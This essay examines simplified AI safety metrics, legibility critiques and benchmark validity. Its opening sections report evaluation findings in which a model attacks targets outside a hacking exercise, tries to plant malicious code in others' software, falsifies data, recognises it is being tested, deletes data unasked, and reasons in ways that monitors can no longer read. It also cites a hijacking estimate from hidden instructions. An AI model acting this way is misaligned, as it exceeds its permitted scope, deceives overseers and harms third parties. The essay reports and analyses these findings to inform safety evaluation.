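# Simplified AI safety metrics for decision-makers and the cost of legibility

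## What a simplified safety metric is and why decision-makers ask for one

A simplified safety metric is a number, grade or category that stands for a larger and messier body of evidence about an AI system or the company that builds it. Examples include benchmark scores, letter grades for AI companies, risk tiers and stated probabilities of catastrophe. These metrics exist mainly for decision-makers such as ministers, regulators, board members and executives, who must permit, fund, deploy or halt a system but cannot assess the technical evidence themselves. Simplifying the evidence makes the situation legible, meaning that an outsider with little local knowledge can understand it and compare it with others, but it also discards detail.

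### One release and the evidence behind it

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Most of what the public knows about the evidence for that decision is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a long technical document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards.

One of its main claims is that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that Astra more reliably does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model produce the next turn in a simulated workspace, and used an automated monitor to flag misconduct. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

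Outside testers were less reassured. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. UK AISI could not yet tell how far Astra acted this way because it had worked out that the targets were fake. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In its test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and about half at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing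 time, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

OpenAI saw progress, one outside group declined to draw that conclusion, and another was still running follow-up experiments. Everyone was also assuming that Astra behaves in real use as it does in simulations, which nobody had tested properly.

On release day OpenAI also published a short version, *Safety overview* (2026), which has seven numbered points. The third is that Astra is better aligned than Sol, supported by the halved number of flags. The overview leaves out UK AISI's and Apollo's results, but it does include some bad news: its fifth point is that Astra has become harder to monitor. An aide with one line for Astra in a minister's briefing note would have to cut further, perhaps to "Astra: Critical for cyber, High for biology, better aligned than predecessor,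 stronger safeguards in place." OpenAI's evidence gives some support to every part of that line, but a minister who read only the line would have no reason to ask about the 60 runs.

### Indicator, construct, proxy, aggregation

The word "High" in that line is an indicator, also called a metric. The property an indicator is meant to capture is called the construct, which here is whether the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Nobody can test that directly and safely at scale, so OpenAI uses proxies, which are measurable substitutes for the construct. It hypothesises that hands-on laboratory skill is a main obstacle for novices, and it runs four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It sets a threshold for each test based on how well human experts do.

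| Test | Line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Aggregation combines several measurements into one figure by a rule. OpenAI counted three results out of four above the line and decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution. That count depends on the last column, which credits refusals as correct answers. Astra refuses many dangerous questions, and a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance, so OpenAI scores them this way to get a cautious upper bound. On the raw scores, only two of the four tests are over the line. OpenAI adds that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become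 too easy to be informative, and that it may retire them. The single word "High" therefore combines a hypothesis about novices, four expert baselines and a decision about how to score refusals. That doesn't make it the wrong answer, and erring upwards is sensible when the harm is severe.

### Four kinds of indicator and four jobs

Indicators come as scores, grades, tiers or probabilities. A score is a position on a numerical scale. One example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose. Its average fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A grade is a verdict on quality, like the "Very Good" that several leading models received on the safety benchmark AILuminate. Other bodies grade whole companies. A tier is one of a few ordered categories with required safeguards or permissions attached, like OpenAI's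 "Critical" for cyber capability. A probability is the stated chance of an event. For example, the testing firm Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts to hijack Astra with hidden instructions would succeed. That estimate is based on repeated trials. A person's p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, looks similar in print but isn't based on any trials.

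People use these figures for at least four purposes: to inform themselves, to make comparisons, to trigger action, and to justify a decision afterwards. Many complaints about metrics are about people using a figure for a purpose it wasn't built for.

A decision-maker who is looking for information wants the whole pattern, including the awkward parts. The difference between UK AISI's two counts is informative because it shows that Astra's behavior depended heavily on how clearly the instructions set the limits. Pooling the counts gives 62 runs in 999, or about 6%, which is not the rate in either situation.

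Comparing models requires identical test conditions, and realism matters less. OpenAI's counts of 34 and 73 flags provide a decent comparison of two models because both faced the same tasks. But OpenAI warns against reading the comparison as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where the tasks are different. Similarly, AILuminate's ratings let a buyer rank models under ordinary use, but Stanford HAI reports that safety performance dropped for every model tested when testers tried to break the safeguards.

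A trigger should be clear and go off early. On August 7, four weeks before the release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Although no one had established that it had, the doubt was enough for OpenAI to expand its testing, slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. This is the best argument for simple tiers, since a forty-page account of the uncertainties might not have stopped anything. However, the same caution makes scores harder to compare across models. Because refusals count as successes in the biology tests, some of Astra's reported scores were well above those of earlier models, and OpenAI attributes the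 jumps mostly to safety training, not to greater ability. Someone plotting those scores over time would see what looked like a sudden increase in danger, when mostly the model was refusing more often.

Justifying a decision requires a documented reason that others can check. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, had become a much less reliable guide to misbehaviour. It released the model anyway, saying it was confident because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. That reason is clear and backed by tests, but it gives little information about whether Astra is safe enough. In one deliberately hard test, run without its production safeguards, Sol attacked planted decoys 55.4% of the time, so a model could do better than Sol and still not be safe enough.

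### Why the demand persists

The most obvious reason decision-makers ask for a simplified metric is lack of time. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes policymakers as facing an "impossible task" and reports that many have begun asking commercial language models to interpret and even score AI bills, although the answers vary with the prompt and the model. People who will accept such inconsistent scores are short of time, and probably of trusted advisers too.

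Officials also leave, and governments change policy. President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A written tier or threshold is much easier to hand over to a successor than an official's judgement.

Another reason to ask for a simple metric is the need to treat companies alike. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for broad release. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank,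 grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that without public rules a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter. A published threshold that applied to every developer would address much of that concern.

Finally, a metric helps officials defend their decisions. They must answer to the company if they block a release, and to everyone else if they allow one that goes wrong. A decision based on a threshold set in advance is easier to defend than one based on personal judgement. This fits the historian Theodore Porter's argument that officials rely on numbers most where outsiders distrust their judgement.

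### Evaluations as an instrument of governance

Governments have begun to develop simplified safety metrics. Ten days before the export controls, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order disclaims mandatory licensing.

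Opinions of this arrangement differ mostly over who controls the benchmark. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights welcomes a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and considers it a stronger basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order that preceded it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and rules on who meets it, which leaves no qualified outsider in a position to catch errors. The order gives a benchmark an official place in release decisions, but the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight any test result carries.

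*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), a technical guidance paper, diagrams the same sequence. A question about what could go wrong becomes a requirement with a threshold, and the requirement becomes a set of repeated test runs. The runs produce a signal, such as pass or fail, which informs a decision to "deploy or block".

The fullest legal analysis of this development is *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* by Abdu and Jacobs (2026). They argue that evaluations are being used in place of standards as the main tool of soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct without binding it. A technical standard, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, has authority because experts agreed on it through a recognised procedure, often one that gives manufacturers, users and regulators a voice. In other industries, an evaluation then checks a product against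 the agreed standard. In AI, the evaluation comes first and an agreed standard may never follow, yet companies and officials talk about the result as though it had a standard's authority. Abdu and Jacobs call this the standards metaphor. They think it appeals to policymakers because evaluations look neutral, expert and quantitative, and seem to apply wherever AI is used.

They worry that authority moves from specialists in fields such as consumer protection and civil rights to specialists in AI, many of whom work for the companies under evaluation. They also worry that a company can choose the tests that suit it, because there is little consensus on which tests are right for which purpose. The biology tier illustrates the first worry, since OpenAI set the lines, chose the rule for refusals and announced the result. It is a weaker example of the second, because the rule OpenAI chose made its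 model look more dangerous.

Much of Abdu and Jacobs's evidence consists of mission statements, company web pages and testimony, so it documents how people talk about evaluations better than how officials use them. The later executive order fills some of that gap. Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before the tests, and they want the public to have a say in both, but they don't want to abolish evaluations. "Governance by evaluation is not the problem," they write. They also doubt that presenting evaluations as standards would help, since it would give more authority to the underlying political choices.

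Their argument concerns who makes the indicators and by what right. Other critics object to the indicators themselves, on three grounds. The first is omission. The phrase "better aligned", for example, leaves out UK AISI's 60 runs and Apollo's refusal to draw a conclusion. The second is that measurement distorts behaviour. Once a release or a reputation depends on a figure, people have a reason to improve the figure instead of the thing it stands for, and a model that recognises a test may do something similar. The third is false precision, stating a figure more exactly than the evidence supports. OpenAI, for example, reported that Astra scored 0.528 on a biological design test that asks a model to predict how well altered virus shells will assemble, against a danger threshold of 0.600 that OpenAI described as preliminary.

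## Legibility and audit culture: the critiques and how far they apply to AI

The complaint that simple official figures leave things out, and then change what they describe, is older than today's AI. Between 1995 and 1998, a historian, an anthropologist, an accounting professor and a political scientist each published a version of it, using the examples of dams, universities, audits and forests. Their arguments are narrower than a general claim that measurement is harmful, and they disagree about whether the trouble starts with officials who have too much power or too little.

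### The forest that officials could count

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, begins with the history of forestry. Early modern rulers wanted to know only how much revenue a forest's timber would yield each year. That figure left out the fodder, thatch, fruit and medicines that peasants took from the same trees. From about 1765, foresters in Prussia and Saxony worked to make the figure reliable. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree. They marked each tree with the nail for its size, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the timber in a standard tree of each size, and officials could use the resulting tables to estimate a forest's yield from their desks.

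The forest was harmed only when foresters began planting woods to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted straight rows of same-age trees, often all Norway spruce. The first crop grew very well. But a crop could take eighty years to mature, so the method had spread around the world before the results of the second crop were clear. A forester whom Scott quotes put the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott's explanation is that the first crop lived off soil the old mixed forest had built up, and that foresters had cleared away much of what would have renewed it. Foresters later put up nesting boxes for the missing birds and had schoolchildren tend ant colonies.

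The method looked best in the decades when other countries were deciding whether to copy it, and that timing matters for anyone judging a new metric.

The tables had no place for what Scott calls metis, a Greek word for practical knowledge that people get only from experience. A captain who can cross an ocean still hands the ship to a local pilot at the harbour mouth, because the pilot knows that port's sandbars and currents. Formal systems depend on such knowledge more than their designers admit. Workers show this in a work-to-rule strike, when they follow every written instruction exactly and production nearly stops.

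Scott does not think simplification alone causes disasters. He lists four conditions and says a full-scale disaster needs all of them:

1. The state simplifies nature or society so that it can administer it.
2. Its planners hold a "high-modernist" ideology, an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines.
3. The state is authoritarian, and willing to use force to carry out the design.
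4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

Soviet collectivisation and Tanzania's forced villages are among Scott's main cases, but he calls simplifications by themselves "unremarkable tools of modern statecraft", as necessary to social welfare as to tyranny. In his most famous example, the spruce forest, peasants lost a livelihood and yields fell, which was bad but well short of famine.

### Why officials want numbers

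Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them. He writes that "objectivity lends authority to officials who have very little of their own." His central case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs, and for some years the Corps was largely free to choose how it calculated them. Its methods became stricter and more uniform as railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked them. French state engineers were at least as good at mathematics, but they belonged to a secure elite and could combine calculation with their own judgement.

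This protection can reduce accuracy. Scott quotes Porter on the "strong incentive to prefer precise and standardizable measures to highly accurate ones". An official facing criticism is better off with a method that opponents can repeat than with a more accurate estimate that depends on one expert's judgment.

Porter also describes experts who resisted standard numbers. In 1853 a committee of the British Parliament looked for a way for the public to tell which life insurance companies were sound. Leading actuaries told the committee that no fixed rule could replace an actuary's judgement. Their argument had merit because companies' policies and investments differed, but they also had an interest in remaining the only people who could judge whether a company was sound. An AI company that says its models are too complicated for a standard test is in much the same position, and a regulator has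 to take both its argument and its self-interest seriously.

### What auditors look at

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor and former financial auditor, sets out to explain why Britain had begun to audit medicine, teaching and the environment as well as company accounts. He attributes the growth to political demands for accountability, and argues that those demands exceeded what auditors could deliver.

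Much of the problem is that auditors examine a company's internal controls, meaning the procedures, sign-offs and records with which the company checks itself. They do this because nobody can recheck every transaction in a large company. Power calls this approach "the control of control". An auditor who applies it to a hospital can confirm that the hospital has a system for reviewing its surgery without learning whether the surgery is any good.

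Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. In decoupling, a separate office satisfies the auditors while everyone else in the organisation carries on as before. In colonisation, auditing changes the work itself, and staff start doing whatever is easiest to record. A summary of Power's research in the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, gives an example that looks like colonisation. Value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether policies worked, but they tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and cost. Universities submit these summaries to be scored, so the summary is itself a product of the kind of auditing Power studied. *In checking, we trust*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, concludes that auditing is never neutral.

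Maltby acknowledges at the start of *There is no such thing as audit society* that Power's phrases caught on well outside accounting. Their popularity is a reason to use them with some care. Decoupling and colonisation are near opposites, so almost anything an audited organisation does could seem to confirm one or the other. The theory is more useful when the person applying it says in advance which one they expect.

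The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about British universities, where official assessors had begun to grade research and teaching. Her 1997 essay *Improving Ratings* contains the best-known sentence in this literature: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example is the upper-second-class degree. The more universities expect every student to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting, who had taken it from the economist Charles Goodhart. She was also interested in how a score that begins as a description of how a department is doing soon becomes a standard for what its members ought to do.

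### Law schools on a single scale

Ranking things that differ in kind requires putting them on one scale, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens called commensuration in a 1998 article. Prices, cost-benefit ratios and exam marks all do this. Commensuration makes comparison easy by discarding whatever the scale can't express, and some people object to the conversion itself. Espeland had studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded Yavapai land, which many Yavapai refused to treat as something with a price. But commensuration can also help people with little power. Campaigners for equal pay have scored different jobs on a common scale to show that employers underpaid work done mostly by women.

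The best evidence on how a public ranking affects the organisations it ranks comes from Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of American law schools. *U.S. News & World Report* ranks these schools by a weighted formula that has included reputation surveys, admission test scores and graduates' employment. Espeland and Sauder drew on observation and on interviews with deans, other administrators and students, more than 200 people by the time of their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). They found that schools shifted scholarship money from applicants who needed it towards applicants with high test scores. Careers staff tracked down graduates to record their employment status when they could have been advising students. Some schools steered applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the formula ignored at the time.

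Espeland and Sauder also explain why small differences mattered so much. Applicants respond to last year's rank, and so do the academics and lawyers who fill in the reputation surveys, so a gap that began as noise can become real. *Rating the Rankings*, their short account of the research in Contexts, adds that one school can rise only if another falls, so a school that stands still while its rivals make their numbers look better will drop. The rankings had all these effects even though the magazine had no legal power over anyone.

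The study gives stronger evidence of what schools did than of what students lost. It had no comparable group of unranked American law schools, and deans have their own reasons to blame a magazine. Still, administrators described many specific practices against their own interest. In a companion article, Espeland and Sauder compared law schools with business schools, which several publications rank by different formulas, and concluded that no single ranking had as much influence there. That is an argument for several competing AI safety ratings, even if a minister would find them harder to use than a single one.

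### The argument as four premises, applied to AI

The critiques combine into one argument:

1. People who govern from a distance need simplified records.
2. Simplified records leave out local, practical knowledge.
3. Institutions reshape the work to fit the records.
4. The outcome that everyone cared about therefore gets worse.

The last line follows from the others only if the missing knowledge matters and the reshaping does damage. Both conditions have to be checked case by case, and AI differs from forests and law schools in several ways.

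The need for simplification is hard to dispute, because neither a minister nor the chief executive of the company that ran them will read tens of thousands of simulated coding tasks. Scott observes that factories and private bureaucracies rely on the same kind of central overview as states do. He also sensibly argues that a simplified record, like a map, should be faulted for lacking detail only if it omits something its purpose requires. OpenAI's count of misconduct flags passes this test as a comparison of two models, but not as a forecast of how Astra will behave in a hospital or a bank.

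The premise about local knowledge applies only partly to AI. Some people do have something like metis, the practical knowledge that comes from experience and that formal descriptions leave out. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, for example, learned that a clearer instruction stopped almost all of Astra's out-of-bounds attacks. But the farmers in Scott's book had worked the same land for generations and suffered the consequences of their own mistakes, while Apollo Research had three days with Astra. A new model may arrive a few months later and behave differently, so experience with the last one may not carry over. Even the developer often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

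A simple AI metric, then, often leaves out the fact that nobody knows the answer. Scott's planners could have done much better by asking the peasants, but a minister who asks the engineers will get a better-informed guess, along with some disagreement about it, and may have to pay for research or wait.

The reshaping premise looks strong for AI models, since a developer can retrain a model far faster than a forester can replant a wood. The evidence is thinner for AI companies, because nobody seems to have followed one from the inside before and after a rating began, as Espeland and Sauder did with law schools. There are reasons to expect both of Power's failures. Decoupling seems more likely with written safety frameworks, because a policy team can update a framework without changing how models are trained, while colonisation seems more likely with test scores, because the people who train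 models watch those scores closely.

California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, comes close to what Power called the control of control. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer can comply fully with a weak framework that it wrote itself. But the law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, and both can reveal facts that the framework misses.

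Reshaping work to fit a record does not have to do harm, either. Scott describes chicken farms whose buildings, feed and schedules a corporation has standardised so thoroughly that one specialist could inspect a hundred of them. He rightly counts this as a loss of control for the farmers. But engineers also put access panels in aircraft so that mechanics can see inside, and nobody calls that a distortion of the aircraft. A safety standard that led developers to keep better logs, or to build models whose reasoning outsiders could follow, would reshape the developers' work to fit a record and make it safer.

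The claim that metrics make outcomes worse is the hardest to support for AI. It requires a comparison with what would have happened without the metric, which the law-school study could not provide even for law schools. The closest AI case suggests the opposite, since OpenAI slowed Astra's development because the model might belong in the "Critical" tier. But that is only one case, and the evidence is mostly the company's own account. The spruce forest also shows the risk of judging too early, since a forester who looked only at the first crop would have approved of the method.

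### Who is strong and who is weak

The biggest difference between AI and Scott's cases is the balance of power. Scott's subjects were peasants and forest dwellers, and the state could force its design on them. Staying hard to read was often their only protection against taxation and conscription. An AI company holds the model, the test results and most of the experts, and a regulator usually depends on it for access. If the company has found something alarming, staying hard to read protects a product launch, and there is less reason to sympathize with that than with a villager hiding grain.

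The Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in 2025, which is one sign that companies are becoming less transparent. Its compilers had also revised the questions, so the drop may exaggerate the change. Still, publishing a score clearly did not shame the industry into steady improvement.

In November 2022 Yale's and Harvard's law schools announced that they would stop giving data to *U.S. News*. The magazine ranked them anyway and changed its formula to meet some of the critics' complaints. It could still rank them because the body that accredits American law schools makes them publish admissions and employment figures. Raters' independence depends on disclosure that the organizations they grade cannot withdraw, and those who grade AI companies have much less of it to fall back on when a company stops answering questions.

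AI regulators look more like Porter's embattled engineers than Stalin's planners in how much they know, but they don't look weak in what they can enforce. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable ended public access to both models at once. Scott describes a precedent for this combination of power and ignorance. The seventeenth-century French crown could not tell what its subjects were able to pay, so it sometimes punished towns that fell short by quartering soldiers in them, which often ruined the towns. Better records later allowed states to tax people more closely according to their means. A government that can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one may likewise have to either ban some safe models or allow some dangerous ones.

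This is the core of the accountability defence of legibility, and Scott concedes most of it. He writes that a society officials can't read obstructs any effective intervention, whether for "plunder or public welfare", and that making it readable breaks up "local monopolies of information". He credits state simplifications with public health programmes and equality before the law. He also grants that metis was never democratic, since guilds and other groups guarded their skills as monopolies. Requiring AI companies to publish comparable results can be defended as a way to break up a monopoly of that sort, since the public otherwise has to take each company's word.

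Scott also warns that legibility gives new advantages to whoever sits at the centre and can read the records. His example is a 1941 map of Amsterdam, made by the city's statistics office under Nazi occupation, on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The map helped the occupiers find the people they deported, though Scott points out that the same information could in principle have helped someone feed them. Who can read the results matters for AI metrics too. The classified cyber benchmark that the US government ordered in 2026 would make models legible to security agencies, and perhaps to the developers, but not to anyone else. Those left out would include the people who live with an AI system's effects, who most resemble Scott's villagers.

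Scott also concedes that large companies simplify as drastically as states, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay." This weakens the case for doing without safety metrics. Without a safety score, an AI company's managers are unlikely to rely on local knowledge instead. They will still have revenue, user numbers and capability benchmarks, and will base their decisions on those.

### Problems that leaders can see

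AI safety researchers also use "legible" in a second sense. In Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI's deployment while the problem remains open. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Scott's term describes a population or a forest that someone has made readable by simplifying it, while Wei Dai's describes how well particular people understand a problem. Leaders can understand a problem that has no score, and giving them a precise score does not ensure that they understand the problem behind it.

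Wei Dai argues that solving only the legible problems, those that leaders can see, can make things worse. In this argument, leaders won't deploy very powerful AI while they can see unsolved problems, so solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems they can't see. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk, while making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

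Wei Dai's examples of legible problems are models that help terrorists build bioweapons and models that say they want humanity extinct. The essay gives no examples of illegible problems because most readers would dismiss any example as unreal, but Wei Dai later published a separate list.

Several replies dispute the assumption that leaders stop when they see a problem. One commenter recalled that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to push a company into deploying a system even with a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Wei Dai answered that the argument survives if "legible" is replaced with "actually likely to gate deployment". That change works, but the argument then applies to fewer problems. OpenAI released Astra knowing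 that its written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to misbehaviour. Leaders were not waiting for a solution to that problem, so solving it would not have brought the release forward.

Other replies accept that leaders sometimes stop and question what follows:

- One commenter worried less about false confidence than about the fixes themselves, which can make hidden problems worse. The example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
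- The researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument, as Wei Dai paraphrases it, is that visible problems can be stepping stones. Researchers may need to learn to align today's models before they can align much stronger ones. Wei Dai doubts that the dependence is so tight, and asks whether there are still less visible problems that would be safer to work on.
- Legibility may come by degrees. In that case, working on a half-understood problem is a good way to get leaders to understand it.
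- Visible problems may simply be the important ones. If so, the argument would move scarce researchers from urgent work to what one sceptic called "fruitless navel-gazing".

No side of this exchange has data, and the disagreement is largely about how often an open problem that leaders understand delays a release. If such problems almost never delay releases, solving them brings releases forward very little. The worry grows as safety thresholds become more binding. A regulator who makes a safety test binding also promises, in effect, that a model which passes may go ahead, so that regulator has more reason than anyone to ask what the test leaves out.

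A commenter asked whether leaders understood the danger of acting only on problems they could understand. Wei Dai replied that this might be the most important illegible problem, and that solving it should perhaps come first.

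## Whether benchmark scores measure safety

A regulator who approves any model that passes a test is relying on the test to measure what its name suggests. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI developers did, because nobody can observe a trait like anxiety directly, and they developed ways to check whether a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. They call this property construct validity. A benchmark here is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score gives evidence for claims about what it targets.

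### From 817 questions to a claim about truthfulness

TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and the common wrong answer is that they get arthritis. In the MC1 version, the model chooses from a list that contains one true answer, and its score is the percentage of questions it gets right. Researchers use that score in arguments about whether a model is truthful, and sometimes about whether it deceives people.

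Reliability, a separate property, means that a test gives the same result twice. TruthfulQA is reliable in this sense because the questions stay the same and a program marks the answers, so a model that scores 72% today should score close to 72% tomorrow. But its 817 questions are only a sample of the misconceptions it could have covered. That gives the score a margin of error of about three points either way, so a two-point lead over another model may not reflect a real difference.

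Validity concerns whether a score of 72% justifies the conclusion that "this model is truthful". Anyone who draws that conclusion assumes that these misconceptions can stand for falsehoods in general, that the model is as accurate when it writes freely as when it picks from a list, and that it didn't learn the answers from a copy of the test in its training data. The score is even weaker evidence about whether the model deceives people. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes a distinction between truthful statements, which match the world, and honest ones, which match what the speaker believes. A model could therefore know all 817 answers and still lie to a customer about a refund.

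### Safetywashing

In 2024 Ren and colleagues asked whether TruthfulQA and other safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine and common sense among other things, and rescaled the benchmarks so that all had the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. A model's position on that combination became its capabilities score. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation between the models.
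3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse order.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

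| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
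| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A company can train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce that the model is safer, without having done any safety work. This need not be deliberate. One part of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, contains questions whose answers are stated in the text. These questions serve only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Google DeepMind reported higher scores on that part as a safety result, although that part's correlation with capability was 76.8%.

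The correlations describe models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, and can change from one generation to the next. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older tests of robustness to tricky wording once measured something distinct but stopped doing so as models improved.

### What a correlation with capability can show

TruthfulQA may still measure truthfulness despite its 81.2% correlation with capability, since more capable models may know more and be more truthful as a result. Ren and colleagues allow for this. When a benchmark measures a real safety property but also correlates with capability, they expect the property to improve as models grow, and they advise safety researchers to work on something else. That advice is about research priorities, and a health service choosing a model to answer patients' questions would still want the more truthful one, even if its truthfulness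 came from greater capability.

The choice of models also matters. The smallest had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest had hundreds of times as many. Across a range that wide, scores will rise on almost any test that requires careful reading. A minister comparing two leading models needs to know whether the benchmark can distinguish them, which a correlation across the whole range doesn't show. Even with a sound benchmark, capability and safety scores may rise together because the companies with the most computing power also spend the most on safety training.

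Ren and colleagues judge WMDP not prone to safetywashing, even though its correlation with capability is about as strong as any in the table. The correlation is negative, so a company can't improve its score by building a bigger model. A strong correlation is therefore not always a sign of a bad benchmark. Their method detects whether a company can raise its safety score just by scaling up, which is useful when assessing a company's claim of progress but doesn't establish whether the benchmark measures safety. As they acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't establish that either. A benchmark that assigned scores at random, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

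*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a fuller test, borrowed from psychology. Measures of the same property should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other properties (discriminant validity). Ren and colleagues concentrated on discriminant validity. To test convergent validity for truthfulness, researchers would need to take several truthfulness benchmarks and look for a signal they share after accounting for capability.

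Sometimes the formula for a safety score is enough to show, without any correlations, that the score also measures capability. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a model's score can improve even if its calibration does not.

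Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration error is zero and the other term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score, the sum of the two, is 0.24. A second model is right 90% of the time but always reports 70% confidence. Its calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the other term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.13. The second model gets a much better (lower) score, although only the first reports its uncertainty accurately.

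Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real chat models. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. In this case, a developer can easily fix the problem by reporting the calibration error by itself.

### Two reviews of the benchmarks themselves

Bean and colleagues asked more broadly how well benchmark developers justify their benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark, and found weaknesses in almost every one.

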